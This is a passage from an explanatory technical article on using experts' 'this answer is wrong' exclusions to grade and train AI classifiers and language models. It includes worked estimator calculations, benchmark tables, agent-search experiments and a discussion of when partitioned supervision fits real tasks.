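Inverse-variance weighting averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose 1,000 records produce 250 "yes" and 750 "no" answers. The system is right on 190 of the "yes" records, or 76%. It avoids the excluded class on 705 of the "no" records, or 94%, which gives a second accuracy estimate of 82%. The estimated variances are 0.00073 and 0.00068, so the weights are 0.48 and 0.52, and the combined estimate is 79.1% (own calculation).

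The maximum likelihood estimate is instead the accuracy that makes all the observed counts most probable. Here it is the root of a quadratic equation, 78.8% in the example (own calculation). The two methods agree closely in large samples. Inverse-variance weighting is slightly biased if the same data supply both the weights and the estimates, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

How much the exclusions add depends on the number of classes. With four fields and 80% accuracy, 1,000 answers are worth about 464 ordinary labels, of which 250 come from the "yes" answers and 214 from the exclusions. With 16 fields and 20% accuracy, they are worth only 76, and most of that comes from the few "yes" answers, since the roughly 937 exclusions add just 13 (own calculation).

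### Tests on benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested the formulas on multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MedQA contains questions from US medical licensing exams, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition mathematics. The system was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, except on MATH, where they used GPT-4.1-nano.

They drew 300 ordinary labels and 300 exclusions per benchmark (120 of each for GPQA), and for the combined estimate they used K − 1 exclusions for every ordinary label. The table gives averages over three runs, with the average standard error of a single run:

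| Benchmark (options) | Ordinary labels | Same number of exclusions | Both, weighted by variance | All ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% |
| MedQA (4) | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 | 92.7% |
| GPQA (4) | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 | 59.5% |
| MATH (5) | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 | 44.2% |
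| MATH, step-by-step prompt (5) | 84.9% ± 2.1 | 80.4% ± 5.0 | 83.9% ± 1.6 | 83.9% |

The estimates from exclusions alone were within about 4 points of the full-benchmark accuracy in every case, although their standard errors were much larger than those from ordinary labels. The combined estimate was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. But it was further off than ordinary labels on MedQA and GPQA, and three runs are too few to rank the methods this way. The combined estimate's smaller standard errors, which the formulas predict, are better evidence for combining the two kinds of label.

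In another test, the researchers used enough exclusions to match the precision of the ordinary labels, and the standard errors did match. But the averages differed from the full-benchmark accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points, a larger gap than three independent runs would usually produce (own calculation). Overlap between the samples may explain this.

The option letters in these benchmarks do not correspond to fields of expertise. For a more realistic partition, Yin and colleagues turned to EDINET-Bench, where the system assigns Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, and to Medical Abstracts, where it sorts research abstracts into five disease categories:

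| Data set | "Yes" answers only | "No" answers only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench, 496 reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| EDINET-Bench, 3,269 reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

The standard errors for the 496 reports are consistent with about 31 "yes" and 465 "no" answers, or one answer per report. The 95% interval for the estimate from exclusions runs from −21% to 43%, and even the combined interval, from 5% to 31%, includes the 6.25% expected from guessing (own calculation). With 3,269 reports, the combined estimate is clearly above guessing. On the medical abstracts, where there are fewer categories and the system is more accurate, the estimate from exclusions is almost as precise as the one from "yes" answers because there are about four times as many exclusions.

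No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated all the exclusions from the known answers, following their formula's uniform assumption. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic and show how much precision to expect, but they cannot show whether real specialists' answers would fit the formula.

### How wrong exclusions change the grade

Suppose a share η of the exclusions wrongly rule out the true class, and these errors are unrelated to the system's own mistakes. A system that is right then gives the ruled-out answer and appears to be wrong. The formula counts this as K − 1 mistakes. A system that is wrong avoids the ruled-out answer and escapes detection. Together, these effects shift the average estimate by

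η(1 − KA)

With ten classes, 80% accuracy and 4% wrong exclusions, the estimated accuracy shifts by 0.04 × (1 − 8) = −28 percentage points, so the system appears to be right only 52% of the time (own derivation).

The next table shows how a system that is 80% accurate would appear at several error rates, if the exclusions are otherwise uniform (own calculation). The crowdworker rates are those that Wang and colleagues measured for CLImage:

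| Source of the error rate | Classes | Wrong exclusions | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.24% | 78% |
| Random specialists who miss 10% of their own cases | 10 | 1.1% | 72% |
| Crowdworkers on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.93% | 52% |
| Crowdworkers on CIFAR-20 | 20 | 2.80% | 38% |

Errors of this kind pull every estimate towards 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. They multiply its distance from 1/K by 1 − Kη, the same "signal left" that governs training. A stronger system therefore loses more points than a weaker one, but on average it still ranks higher as long as η is below 1/K.

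Random specialists do better than the crowdworkers in the table because they rarely have a chance to rule out the true class. Only one specialist in K can make that mistake on a given record. If that specialist wrongly says "no" with probability ε, the share of wrong exclusions is

η = ε/(K − 1 + ε)

With ten fields and a miss rate of 10%, η is 0.1/9.1 ≈ 1.1% and the estimate falls by about 8 points. The drop depends little on the number of fields. At the same miss rate and accuracy, it is 7 points with four fields and 8 with 16 (own calculation).

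Wrong exclusions can also fall on records that the system gets wrong. The shift is then still η(1 − KA), but with A as the system's accuracy on the records with wrong exclusions. With ten fields and 4% wrong exclusions, an accuracy of 50% on those records shifts the grade by −16 points, and an accuracy of zero shifts it by +4 (own derivation). Wrong exclusions can therefore raise a grade by at most η. But if a system shares all the specialists' blind spots, the exclusions do not reveal it.

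### False claims and ways to detect them

A specialist can also wrongly claim a record from another field. Even a low rate of this error can make a large share of the "yes" labels wrong, because with ten fields, nine out of ten specialists can make it. If specialists always recognize records from their own field but wrongly say "yes" to 5% of the others, correct "yes" answers make up 10% of all replies and false ones 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%, so about 31% of the "yes" labels are wrong. For a system with 80% accuracy, the estimate from the "yes" answers then falls to about 56%, while the estimate from the "no" answers is still 80% on average if the false claims are random (own calculation).

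The hospital could ask a second specialist in the same field to check every "yes". That would add about 145 questions per 1,000 records and reduce the share of wrong "yes" labels from 31% to about 2%, if the two specialists make mistakes independently (own calculation).

The protocol also allows two checks that don't require known answers. The share of "yes" replies should be 1/K, and the accuracy estimates from the two kinds of reply should agree. In the example, the "yes" share is 14.5% instead of 10%, a large discrepancy for 1,000 records. A 10% miss rate is much harder to spot because it lowers the share only from 10% to 9%, a drop of about one standard error. Misses and false claims can also offset each other in the "yes" share (own calculation).

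### Correcting for a known error rate

Developers face a similar problem when they use one language model to judge another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the share of accepted answers, q, for the judge's errors:

A = (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

Here s is the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and t is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. An exclusion works like a judge that accepts every answer not ruled out. When no exclusions are wrong, s is 1 and t is 1/(K − 1), and the correction reduces to Yin and colleagues' formula (own derivation). When a share η of exclusions is wrong, s is 1 − η and t is (1 − η)/(K − 1). In the example with ten classes and η = 4%, these values correct the apparent 52% to 80%.

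*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable, with much wider intervals, when the denominator is small. A single exclusion is a very weak judge by this measure, because with ten classes the denominator is only 0.11 even if every exclusion is correct, and 0.07 if 4% are wrong (own calculation).

The error rate also has to be estimated. If the hospital measures it on 500 exclusions with known answers, its standard error is about 0.9 points, which becomes about 10 points in the corrected accuracy. Grading the system directly on the same 500 answers would give a standard error of 1.8 points (own calculation). Measuring the error rate is therefore useful mainly when the known answers come from other questions, such as older cases that doctors have since resolved. However, the specialists may well make fewer mistakes on those cases, so the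 measured rate could be too low for the current ones.

### When the exclusions avoid the system's mistakes

Even correct exclusions can distort the grade if the excluded classes are not chosen at random. Yin and colleagues warn that asking for the most plausible wrong option would invalidate their formula. Suppose a system is right on 70% of four-option questions. Its estimated accuracy is 10% if annotators always rule out the tempting option it picks whenever it errs, and 100% if they always rule out an absurd option it never picks (own calculation). The protocol therefore does not let specialists choose which class to rule out.

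Specialists who decline to answer can reintroduce the problem. A system is most likely to mistake a stroke for heart disease when the symptoms resemble a heart attack, and a cardiologist may well reply "I'm not sure" to the same record. If half the "no" answers that would have exposed the system's mistakes go missing this way, its estimated accuracy rises from 70% to 84% (own calculation). Yin and colleagues suggest treating uncertain answers as a type of noise, but unlike random noise, these omissions make the system look better than it is. A known transition matrix can correct for classes that specialists rule out unusually often, but not for missing answers on the records that the system is likely to get wrong.

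### Choosing between models without true labels

Developers often need to know only which of several models is best. For a fixed set of exclusions, ranking models by q or by estimated accuracy gives the same order, because the formula only rescales q. Yin and colleagues use both scores to search for better AI agents.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the noise, because questions on which they agree cancel out. Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions. Only the first model is right on 8% of them, only the second is right on 4%, and the two give different wrong answers on another 3%. The first model's lead is therefore 4 points, and estimating it from exclusions gives a standard error of 2.3 points. The standard error would be 3.5 points if each model had its own 1,000 questions, and 1.1 points with ordinary labels on shared questions (own calculation).

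Choosing among many versions of a model is riskier, because the best score may be due to luck. The unbiased estimator had mixed results as a validation score, both for forward correction and for the 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues. With the 2017 method, choosing a version by this score instead of the method's own training loss changed accuracy by about one point or less on three sets of simple images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 25.9%, with large variation between runs. At that level of accuracy, an estimate from 5,000 validation exclusions has a standard error of about 3.3 points (own calculation), which is enough to hide many real differences between versions.

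For the CLImage data, Wang and colleagues compared this score with a second one, which measures how much probability a model gives to each observed exclusion. They found no clear winner. The probability score led to the more accurate classifier in 31 of 40 comparisons (own count), although many of the differences were small. Its advantage probably comes from using the model's full probabilities, while the accuracy score records only whether the top answer was ruled out. However, the probability score does not measure how often the model is right.

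They reported that validating without true labels lost up to about 5 points compared with validating with them, but this figure uses the better of the two scores for each method and data set. A project without true labels would have to choose one score in advance. With the accuracy score, the loss reaches 10.6 points, for the 2017 method on ten Tiny ImageNet classes (own calculation).

### Choosing with shortlists

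Shortlists contain more information per item, and model selection with them has worked better. For the PLENCH benchmark, Wang and colleagues defined three criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Covering rate | Share of items for which the model's answer is on the shortlist | Ranks models correctly on average if wrong classes join the lists at random in one of two standard ways |
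| Approximated accuracy | The model's probability for its answer, divided by the total for the shortlist, or 0 if the answer is not on the list | Equals accuracy on average if the shortlists are proper and the model's probabilities are accurate |
| Oracle accuracy | Share of answers that match the true label | Always, but it requires true labels |

When each shortlist leaves out exactly one class, the covering rate equals q and, like q, overstates accuracy. Wang and colleagues proved that the gap between the covering rate and accuracy is at most the error rate times the ambiguity degree γ, which is equivalent to the bound of Cour and colleagues. For a model with 70% accuracy and uniform exclusions from four classes, the limit is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which matches the gap between 90% and 70% in the first example (own calculation).

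Approximated accuracy is meant to remove this overstatement by using the model's own probabilities. For the patient record labelled "not cardiovascular", the answer "neurological" scores 0.67, the same as its weight in PRODEN. A more confident model that gives 0.97 to "neurological" and 0.01 to each other field scores 0.98 without being more accurate (own calculation), so the criterion can favour overconfident models.

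The covering rate proved more dependable on human shortlists. To limit the advantage of true labels, Wang and colleagues let the oracle criterion judge only the final version from each training run. The table gives the test accuracy of the models that each criterion selected, using a ResNet:

| Method and shortlists | Covering rate | Approximated accuracy | Oracle, final version only | Oracle, any version |
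|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN, combined lists | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| PRODEN, longest single lists | 75.0% | 68.5% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Forward correction, combined lists | 81.2% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Forward correction, longest single lists | 70.0% | 43.1% | 70.5% | 71.0% |

Across all methods tested on these images, with both networks, selection by covering rate came within about 5 points of selection by true labels at any stage of training (own calculation). Approximated accuracy did much worse on the longest single lists, nearly 18% of which omit the true class. Wang and colleagues suspect the models' probabilities were unreliable.

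These lists exclude five to seven of the ten classes on average, so the result does not carry over to single exclusions. The covering rate's guarantee also fails if the wrong classes on the lists are the ones the models tend to confuse with the right answer. A model that always picks one of those classes could then score as well as a model that is right.

The choice of criterion has also affected which methods look best. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues write that inconsistent experiments and the lack of principled model selection led researchers to underestimate early, simple methods. Many papers had tuned their methods on true labels, even though these are supposed to be unavailable in this problem. In a pilot experiment for PLENCH, many methods that need little tuning improved more when Wang and colleagues added the true labels to the training data than when they used them to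 choose settings.

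## Can an AI system be trained on "this answer is wrong"?

Developers can improve an AI system using only reports of which answers are wrong. They can search for a better program to run around a language model, or change the model to make its wrong answers less probable. But two of the main experiments, one on each approach, used an answer key to produce these reports.

### Searching for better agents

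Yin and colleagues used exclusions to design AI agents, which here are programs that call a language model several times, for instance to draft several answers and choose among them. They worked with two existing search methods, ADAS and AFlow, which rewrite the program and leave the model unchanged. These methods normally score each candidate program by its accuracy on validation questions with known answers. Yin and colleagues replaced that accuracy with a score computed from exclusions.

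*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced ADAS, in which a language model designs agents. The designer reads an archive of earlier agents with their scores, describes a new agent, writes its code and revises the design twice. The new agent then answers the validation questions, and the designer gets up to five attempts to repair any errors in the code. The agent joins the archive with its score, and the cycle repeats. With true accuracy as the score, the best agent found this way solved 53.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent.

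*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) outlines this loop in ten lines of pseudocode. The labelled examples matter only in the line that evaluates a new agent, so a project can easily swap in a different score.

AFlow, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, arranges complete workflows in a tree. Each round picks an earlier workflow, asks a language model to modify it, tests the result several times and records whether the change helped. The search picks among the n best candidates, including the initial workflow, with probability

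0.2/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(s − s_max)) / (sum of the same exponential over all candidates)

where s is a workflow's score and s_max the highest score. Good workflows are therefore more likely to be developed further, but weaker ones still get a chance.

Yin and colleagues ran both methods with the raw score q, the share of questions on which the agent avoids the excluded option, and with the accuracy estimate calculated from q. These are the accuracies of the resulting agents:

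| Benchmark | Validation / test questions | ADAS, raw score | ADAS, corrected score | AFlow, raw score | AFlow, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88 / 458 | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MATH, multiple choice | 120 / 800 | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical Abstracts | 120 / 800 | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

The main comparison uses the better of the two versions for each method and benchmark. On that basis, both methods beat all seven hand-designed agents on all three benchmarks. A project without known answers would have to choose one score in advance. For ADAS, always taking the better version adds an average of 2.5 points over choosing a score at random (own calculation).

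### What can the correction change?

Both scores rank a fixed set of agents identically, so switching between them can only change which agents the search creates.

Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to noise, because the correction multiplies the variance of the score by (K − 1)². But the correction also multiplies the real differences between agents by K − 1, so the noise is no larger relative to those differences (own reasoning).

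In AFlow, the correction does directly affect which workflow is selected, because the selection formula depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose two workflows for four-option questions avoid the excluded option 90% and 88% of the time, so that their corrected scores are 70% and 64%. If the formula uses percentages, AFlow picks the weaker workflow 35% of the time with raw scores and 17% of the time with corrected ones (own calculation). The correction therefore concentrates the search on the workflow that is currently ahead, but AFlow's results with and without it differ by at most 0.4 points.

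The large differences are in ADAS, which uses the scores only to inform the designer. A designer may respond differently to an archive with scores near 46% than to one with scores near 82%. But the differences could also be due to chance, because two runs of the same search would produce different agents. Telling these explanations apart would require repeated runs with each score.

Chance probably plays a large part, because the validation sets are small. With one exclusion for each of the 88 GPQA questions, the estimated accuracy of an agent that is right 47% of the time has a standard error of 12 points, compared with 5 points with ordinary labels (own calculation). A search that compares many agents this way will often select an agent that scored well by chance.

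The comparison with hand-designed agents also doesn't show how much the exclusions contributed. Running the same searches with true accuracy and with random scores would show how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from trying many programs.

In the original AFlow, the model that modifies the workflows receives logs containing the expected answers as well as the scores. Yin and colleagues describe changes to AFlow's prompt and to the way it extracts answers, but no change to these logs. If the logs still contained the right answers, the AFlow results would not test exclusions alone.

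Yin and colleagues also examined the best agents for the medical abstracts. The ADAS agent lists key medical principles before it classifies the abstract, while the AFlow agent writes a review, generates several answers and combines them. Yin and colleagues take these designs as evidence that exclusions shape how an agent reasons. But reviewing and combining answers are among the building blocks that AFlow supplies, and searches guided by true accuracy have produced similar designs.

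### What a penalty does to the other answers

Exclusions can also change the model itself. Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to four possible answers to a question. It produces answer 1, which a checker marks wrong.

The model computes these probabilities from raw scores z with the softmax formula, p(j) = exp(z(j)) / (sum of exp(z) over all answers). If answer 1's own score rises slightly, p(1) rises at a rate of p(1)(1 − p(1)). If the score of another answer j rises, p(1) falls at a rate of p(1)p(j). A training step that lowers p(1) therefore changes the scores in proportion to

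- −p(1)(1 − p(1)) for answer 1
- +p(1)p(j) for every other answer j

The next table applies this rule with a step size of 1. The last column removes answer 1 and rescales the rest, as someone should who learns only that answer 1 is wrong (own calculation):

| Answer | Probability | Change in score | After one penalty | After ten penalties | Answer 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (marked wrong) | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0 |
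| 2 | 0.30 | +0.150 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The scores of the other answers rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The leading alternative therefore gets the largest increase, which makes the probabilities more uneven. After ten penalties, answer 2 has taken 94% of the probability that answer 1 lost, although a proportional split would have given it 60%. Answer 4 is slightly less likely than at the start.

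The model's existing beliefs thus determine where the probability goes. If answer 2 is correct, the penalty has nearly the same effect as naming that answer. If answer 4 is correct, the model first has to produce answers 2 and 3 and have them marked wrong as well. This takes a few rounds with four options, but a free-form question has practically unlimited wrong answers. Penalties on other solutions don't noticeably raise the probability of a correct solution that the model would never produce.

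Penalties are most informative when the model is confidently wrong. Ruling out an answer the model gives a probability of 0.5 yields one bit of information, compared with 0.0145 bits for an answer it gives a probability of 0.01 (own calculation). This fits Hamdan and Yuret's finding, cited in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), that near-misses teach a model substantially more than random wrong answers do. The 2026 paper therefore trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and uses these solutions as training material.

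### Training only on wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can improve from penalties alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic check compared the final answers with the answer key. One training method used only the wrong solutions, making them less likely, while another used only the right ones, making them more likely. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, used both.

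The table gives the share of problems solved in a single try and in at least one of 256 tries. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems:

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Right solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
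| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Both, right solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

On MATH, penalties alone raised first-try accuracy by 12.5 points, within a point of PPO, but did not change the share of problems solved within 256 tries. The model could already produce nearly all of these solutions and learned to produce them sooner, as expected from the redistribution argument. Training on right solutions alone lowered the share solved within 256 tries by almost six points, because the model concentrated on solutions it had already found and lost some of its variety. The differences on AIME 2025 after 256 tries are weaker evidence, since the test has 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and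 53.3% is only two problems.

The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone brought its first-try score on the MATH test problems to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, while training on right solutions alone brought no improvement. The model evidently had the ability before this training, since it already solved 94.5% of the problems on the first try with the mode switched on.

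If the checker catches every mistake, penalties work as well as rewards because the two have the same goal. The probabilities of all right and wrong solutions add up to 1, so lowering the total for the wrong ones raises the total for the right ones by the same amount. Averaged over all possible solutions, penalties and rewards give identical gradients (own derivation).

The differences in the table must therefore come from practical details, above all from sampling only eight solutions at a time. If all eight are right, rewards keep making those solutions more likely at the expense of other right ones, whereas penalties do not change the model. If all eight are wrong, only penalties change it.

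A checker who marks every wrong solution also reveals which solutions are right by leaving them unmarked. The results of Zhu and colleagues therefore show that a model can learn without explicit rewards, though it may still need someone who knows the answer.

### Keeping penalties under control

Penalties can also destroy a model. The most direct way to penalise a rejected answer is to minimise ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer, but ln p has no lower limit. Training then pushes the answer's score down with a strength of 1 − p, which grows from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, so it pushes hardest on answers the model has almost stopped giving. The same flaw lets a classifier's estimated risk fall below zero.

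Sampling fresh answers from the model removes much of the danger. Zhu and colleagues penalise a solution only when the current model produces it, which happens less often as its probability p falls. The average push is p(1 − p), or about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The factor 1 − p also protects ordinary language, because the penalty applies to every token (a word or part of a word) in a wrong solution, including the many good ones, but hardly changes tokens to which the model gives a 99% probability. PPO and GRPO add clipping, which stops the push once a solution's probability has changed by a set proportion within an update.

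With a fixed collection of rejected answers, the loss has to limit how hard training pushes the model away from them. Unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves, minimises −ln(1 − p). This is the surrogate loss for complementary labels from the earlier section, and its push fades as p approaches zero. KTO, a method from 2024, learns from answers that people have individually marked as good or bad. It compares the model with a reference copy and reduces the push once the model has moved far enough from that copy.

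Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, keep the unlimited penalty and balance it with a second term. Their method minimises

(average of ln p over rejected answers) + β × KL(reference model, trained model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets its weight. The divergence rises steeply if the trained model nearly eliminates an answer that the reference model often gives, so it can offset the penalty.

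If only answer 1 is rejected in the four-answer example, the best solution with β = 2 matches the last column of the table, with answer 1 at 0 and the others at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With β = 4, answer 1 keeps a probability of 0.33. With β below 2, the penalty outweighs the second term and the loss has no lower limit (own calculation). The second term therefore also prevents the leading alternative from taking more than its proportional share.

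The term also proved essential in experiments. On simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid figure walk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from rejected actions alone could quickly collapse without the term and needed β above 1. Learning from accepted actions alone worked with every value of β they tried, including zero.

They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them, and the two lowest-ranked counted as rejected. Gemma improved when trained on the rejected replies alone if β was high enough, though it learned faster from accepted and rejected replies together.

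Their most striking numbers come from a robot that stacks objects. They had recordings of 140,000 attempts and labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad:

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all attempts | 24 |
| Imitation plus extra weight on good actions | 26 |
| Imitation plus penalties for bad actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The robot learned to stack by imitation, and the penalties more than tripled the reward by stopping it from copying the bad attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that they built the data set to make this effect strong.

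### Does the checker know the right answer?

A teacher who checks answers against a key and says only "wrong" gives negative feedback, as does a cardiologist who says "not cardiovascular." The teacher can judge every answer, so those that pass are right, but an answer that passes the cardiologist may still be wrong because the cardiologist can judge only some of them.

Some work from 2026 does without the answer key, but it relies on the model's own judgement instead of an expert's. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) starts from the observation that when a model's answers to a question vary widely, it is easier to tell which are wrong than which is right. The method samples many answers and treats one as wrong if few of the samples agree with it and the model was also unusually uncertain while writing it. The second condition is meant to keep rare but correct answers from being treated as wrong.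 The method does not catch mistakes that the model makes often and confidently.

In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the model solves a problem and then uses its solution to write an instruction that would lead to flawed reasoning. It learns to avoid the kind of reasoning that the instruction induces. The method doesn't require anyone to know the answer, but the model can learn to avoid only the flaws it can describe.

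The term "negative samples" sometimes refers to solutions with wrong final answers that models learn to imitate. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that this training helps models on unfamiliar types of problem. Such solutions presumably contain many useful steps. The result is evidence about the value of flawed reasoning as an example, but it doesn't show whether models benefit from being told that an answer is wrong.

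The next table sorts the experiments by the source of the feedback:

| Experiment | What identifies a wrong answer | Access to right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, agent search | A random wrong option, drawn by computer | Yes, to draw the option |
| Zhu and colleagues | An automatic comparison with the key | Yes |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues, robot | A value function learned from rewards | Indirectly, through the rewards |
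| Abdolmaleki and colleagues, Gemma 2B | A reward model that ranks four replies | No, but it also identifies the better replies |
| *What If Consensus Lies?* | Rarity and uncertainty among the model's answers | No |
| *Negative Self-Distillation* | An instruction written by the model itself | No |

The agent search comes closest to the cardiologist's situation because the score reveals only one random wrong option, but the simulated specialists never made a mistake.

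None of these experiments changed a model's weights using exclusions from randomly chosen specialists, but the theory is encouraging for multiple-choice questions. If a question has K options and each wrong one is equally likely to be excluded, a model's wrong answer will be the excluded one 1/(K − 1) of the time. Penalising excluded answers therefore pushes the model in the same average direction as a full answer key would, but only 1/(K − 1) as strongly (own derivation). With ten options, the specialists would catch one wrong answer in nine on average.

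Free-form answers have no list of options to draw from, so experts will catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. If they caught every kind equally often, the average direction would again be correct. Suppose that answer 3 is right in the four-answer example, and that the expert recognises answer 1 as wrong but cannot judge answer 2. Ten penalties on answer 1 then raise the probability of the right answer from 0.15 to 0.18, and that of answer 2 from 0.30 to 0.69. The model is now wrong 82% of the time, compared with 85% before, but this expert can no longer detect most of its mistakes.

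## When does ruling out help with tasks beyond the expert's knowledge?

Experts can help supervise a task that none of them could solve alone, but only if four conditions hold: the task has a fixed list of answers with exactly one correct, there is an expert for each answer, the experts' "no" replies are reliable, and the expert to ask is chosen at random. Yin and colleagues call this partitioned human supervision. Because they simulated the experts, their results do not show how often real tasks meet these conditions.

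### Three tasks, four conditions

In their slides, Yin and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who rules out a specialty, an analyst who rules out an industry and an engineer who rules out part of a product. The table assesses the medical and engineering examples, along with a scientific claim that spans two fields (own assessment):

| Condition | Diagnosis by specialty | Finding the faulty software component | Claim spanning two fields |
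|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list, one right answer | Fails for patients with two illnesses or an unlisted one | Fails if the fault lies between components or outside them | Fails unless someone turns the claim into a multiple-choice question |
| An expert for each answer | Holds in a large hospital | Usually holds, since each component has a team | No expert covers the link between the fields |
| Dependable "no" | Requires ruling out every illness in the specialty | Requires showing that the whole component works | Each expert can vouch only for one part |
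| Random choice of expert | Easy for stored records, harder for patients awaiting treatment | Easy for past faults, but urgent ones go to the likeliest team | Leaves the other expert's part unchecked |

Diagnosis comes closest to meeting the conditions, especially with stored records, which a hospital can send to random specialists without delaying anyone's treatment.

In the slides' debugging example, an engineer replies that the issue is "not on our end". An engineer who has not looked closely, or who fears blame, may say the same. Yin and colleagues suggest dividing a large service into sectors or a hierarchy of parts. This shortens each list of parts, but someone who hears "not in the payment system" still doesn't know which other branch to search next.

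Ruling out suits the scientific claim least. Suppose a paper reports that a gene protects against dementia. A geneticist can check the laboratory work and a statistician can check the analysis, but neither can certify the whole claim. One could instead ask whether the error lies in the genetics, in the statistics, in the link between them, or nowhere, but there is no expert for the last two options. If 30% of such claims are false, with the errors split equally among the three places, and both experts find every error in their own part, they will approve 80% of the claims, and one in eight of those will be false (own calculation).

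### When no listed answer is right, or several are

Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients have an illness outside all four fields. Every specialist correctly says "no" about them, and any field the AI system picks is wrong. The random exclusion matches the system's answer a quarter of the time, and the accuracy formula counts each match as three mistakes. The formula therefore gives an average accuracy of 25% on these records, although the true accuracy is zero.

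The overall grade changes less than one might expect. If the system is right on 80% of the other records, its true accuracy is 72%. The "no" replies give an estimate of 73%, while the "yes" replies give 80% because they include none of the patients with unlisted illnesses (own calculation).

Patients with two illnesses cause a different error. If a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, the cardiologist says "yes", and the hospital marks the answer "respiratory" as wrong. If 10% of patients were like this, a system that always names a correct field would score only 91% on the "yes" replies (own calculation).

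The share of "yes" replies may not reveal either problem. Unlisted illnesses lower it and patients with two illnesses raise it, so if each problem affects 10% of patients, the share stays at 25%. The hospital could check for both problems by asking all four specialists about a small sample of records. The scheme requires one "yes" per record. A record with no "yes" suggests an unlisted illness or a missed case, and one with two suggests overlapping fields or a false claim (own reasoning).

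Some faults arise only when components interact. Suppose a payment service waits three seconds for a reply, but a stock service sometimes takes four. Each meets its specification, but together they fail. Engineers who inspect their own code will both say "not ours". If they test whether changing their own component removes the fault, both will say "ours". The right answer is the combination, which is not on the list (own example).

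### The authors' replies and stated limits

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap. They point to existing methods for biased, noisy and multiple complementary labels. If one doctor covers both heart and lung disease, a "no" rules out both fields, and methods for multiple complementary labels can use that answer. But those methods still assume that each item has one right answer, so they don't help with a patient who has two illnesses.

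They also argue that random selection greatly reduces the scope for systematic bias. It stops experts from choosing a convenient class to exclude, but they can still share the same gaps in knowledge.

They propose converting open-ended tasks to multiple choice where possible. They note that when a problem is hard to convert, complementary labels may be scarce or have no clear meaning. They add that when people can no longer give feedback and the boundary of the right answer is unclear, ordinary labels fail too, and the field would need new measures of accuracy.

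### Is refuting easier than confirming?

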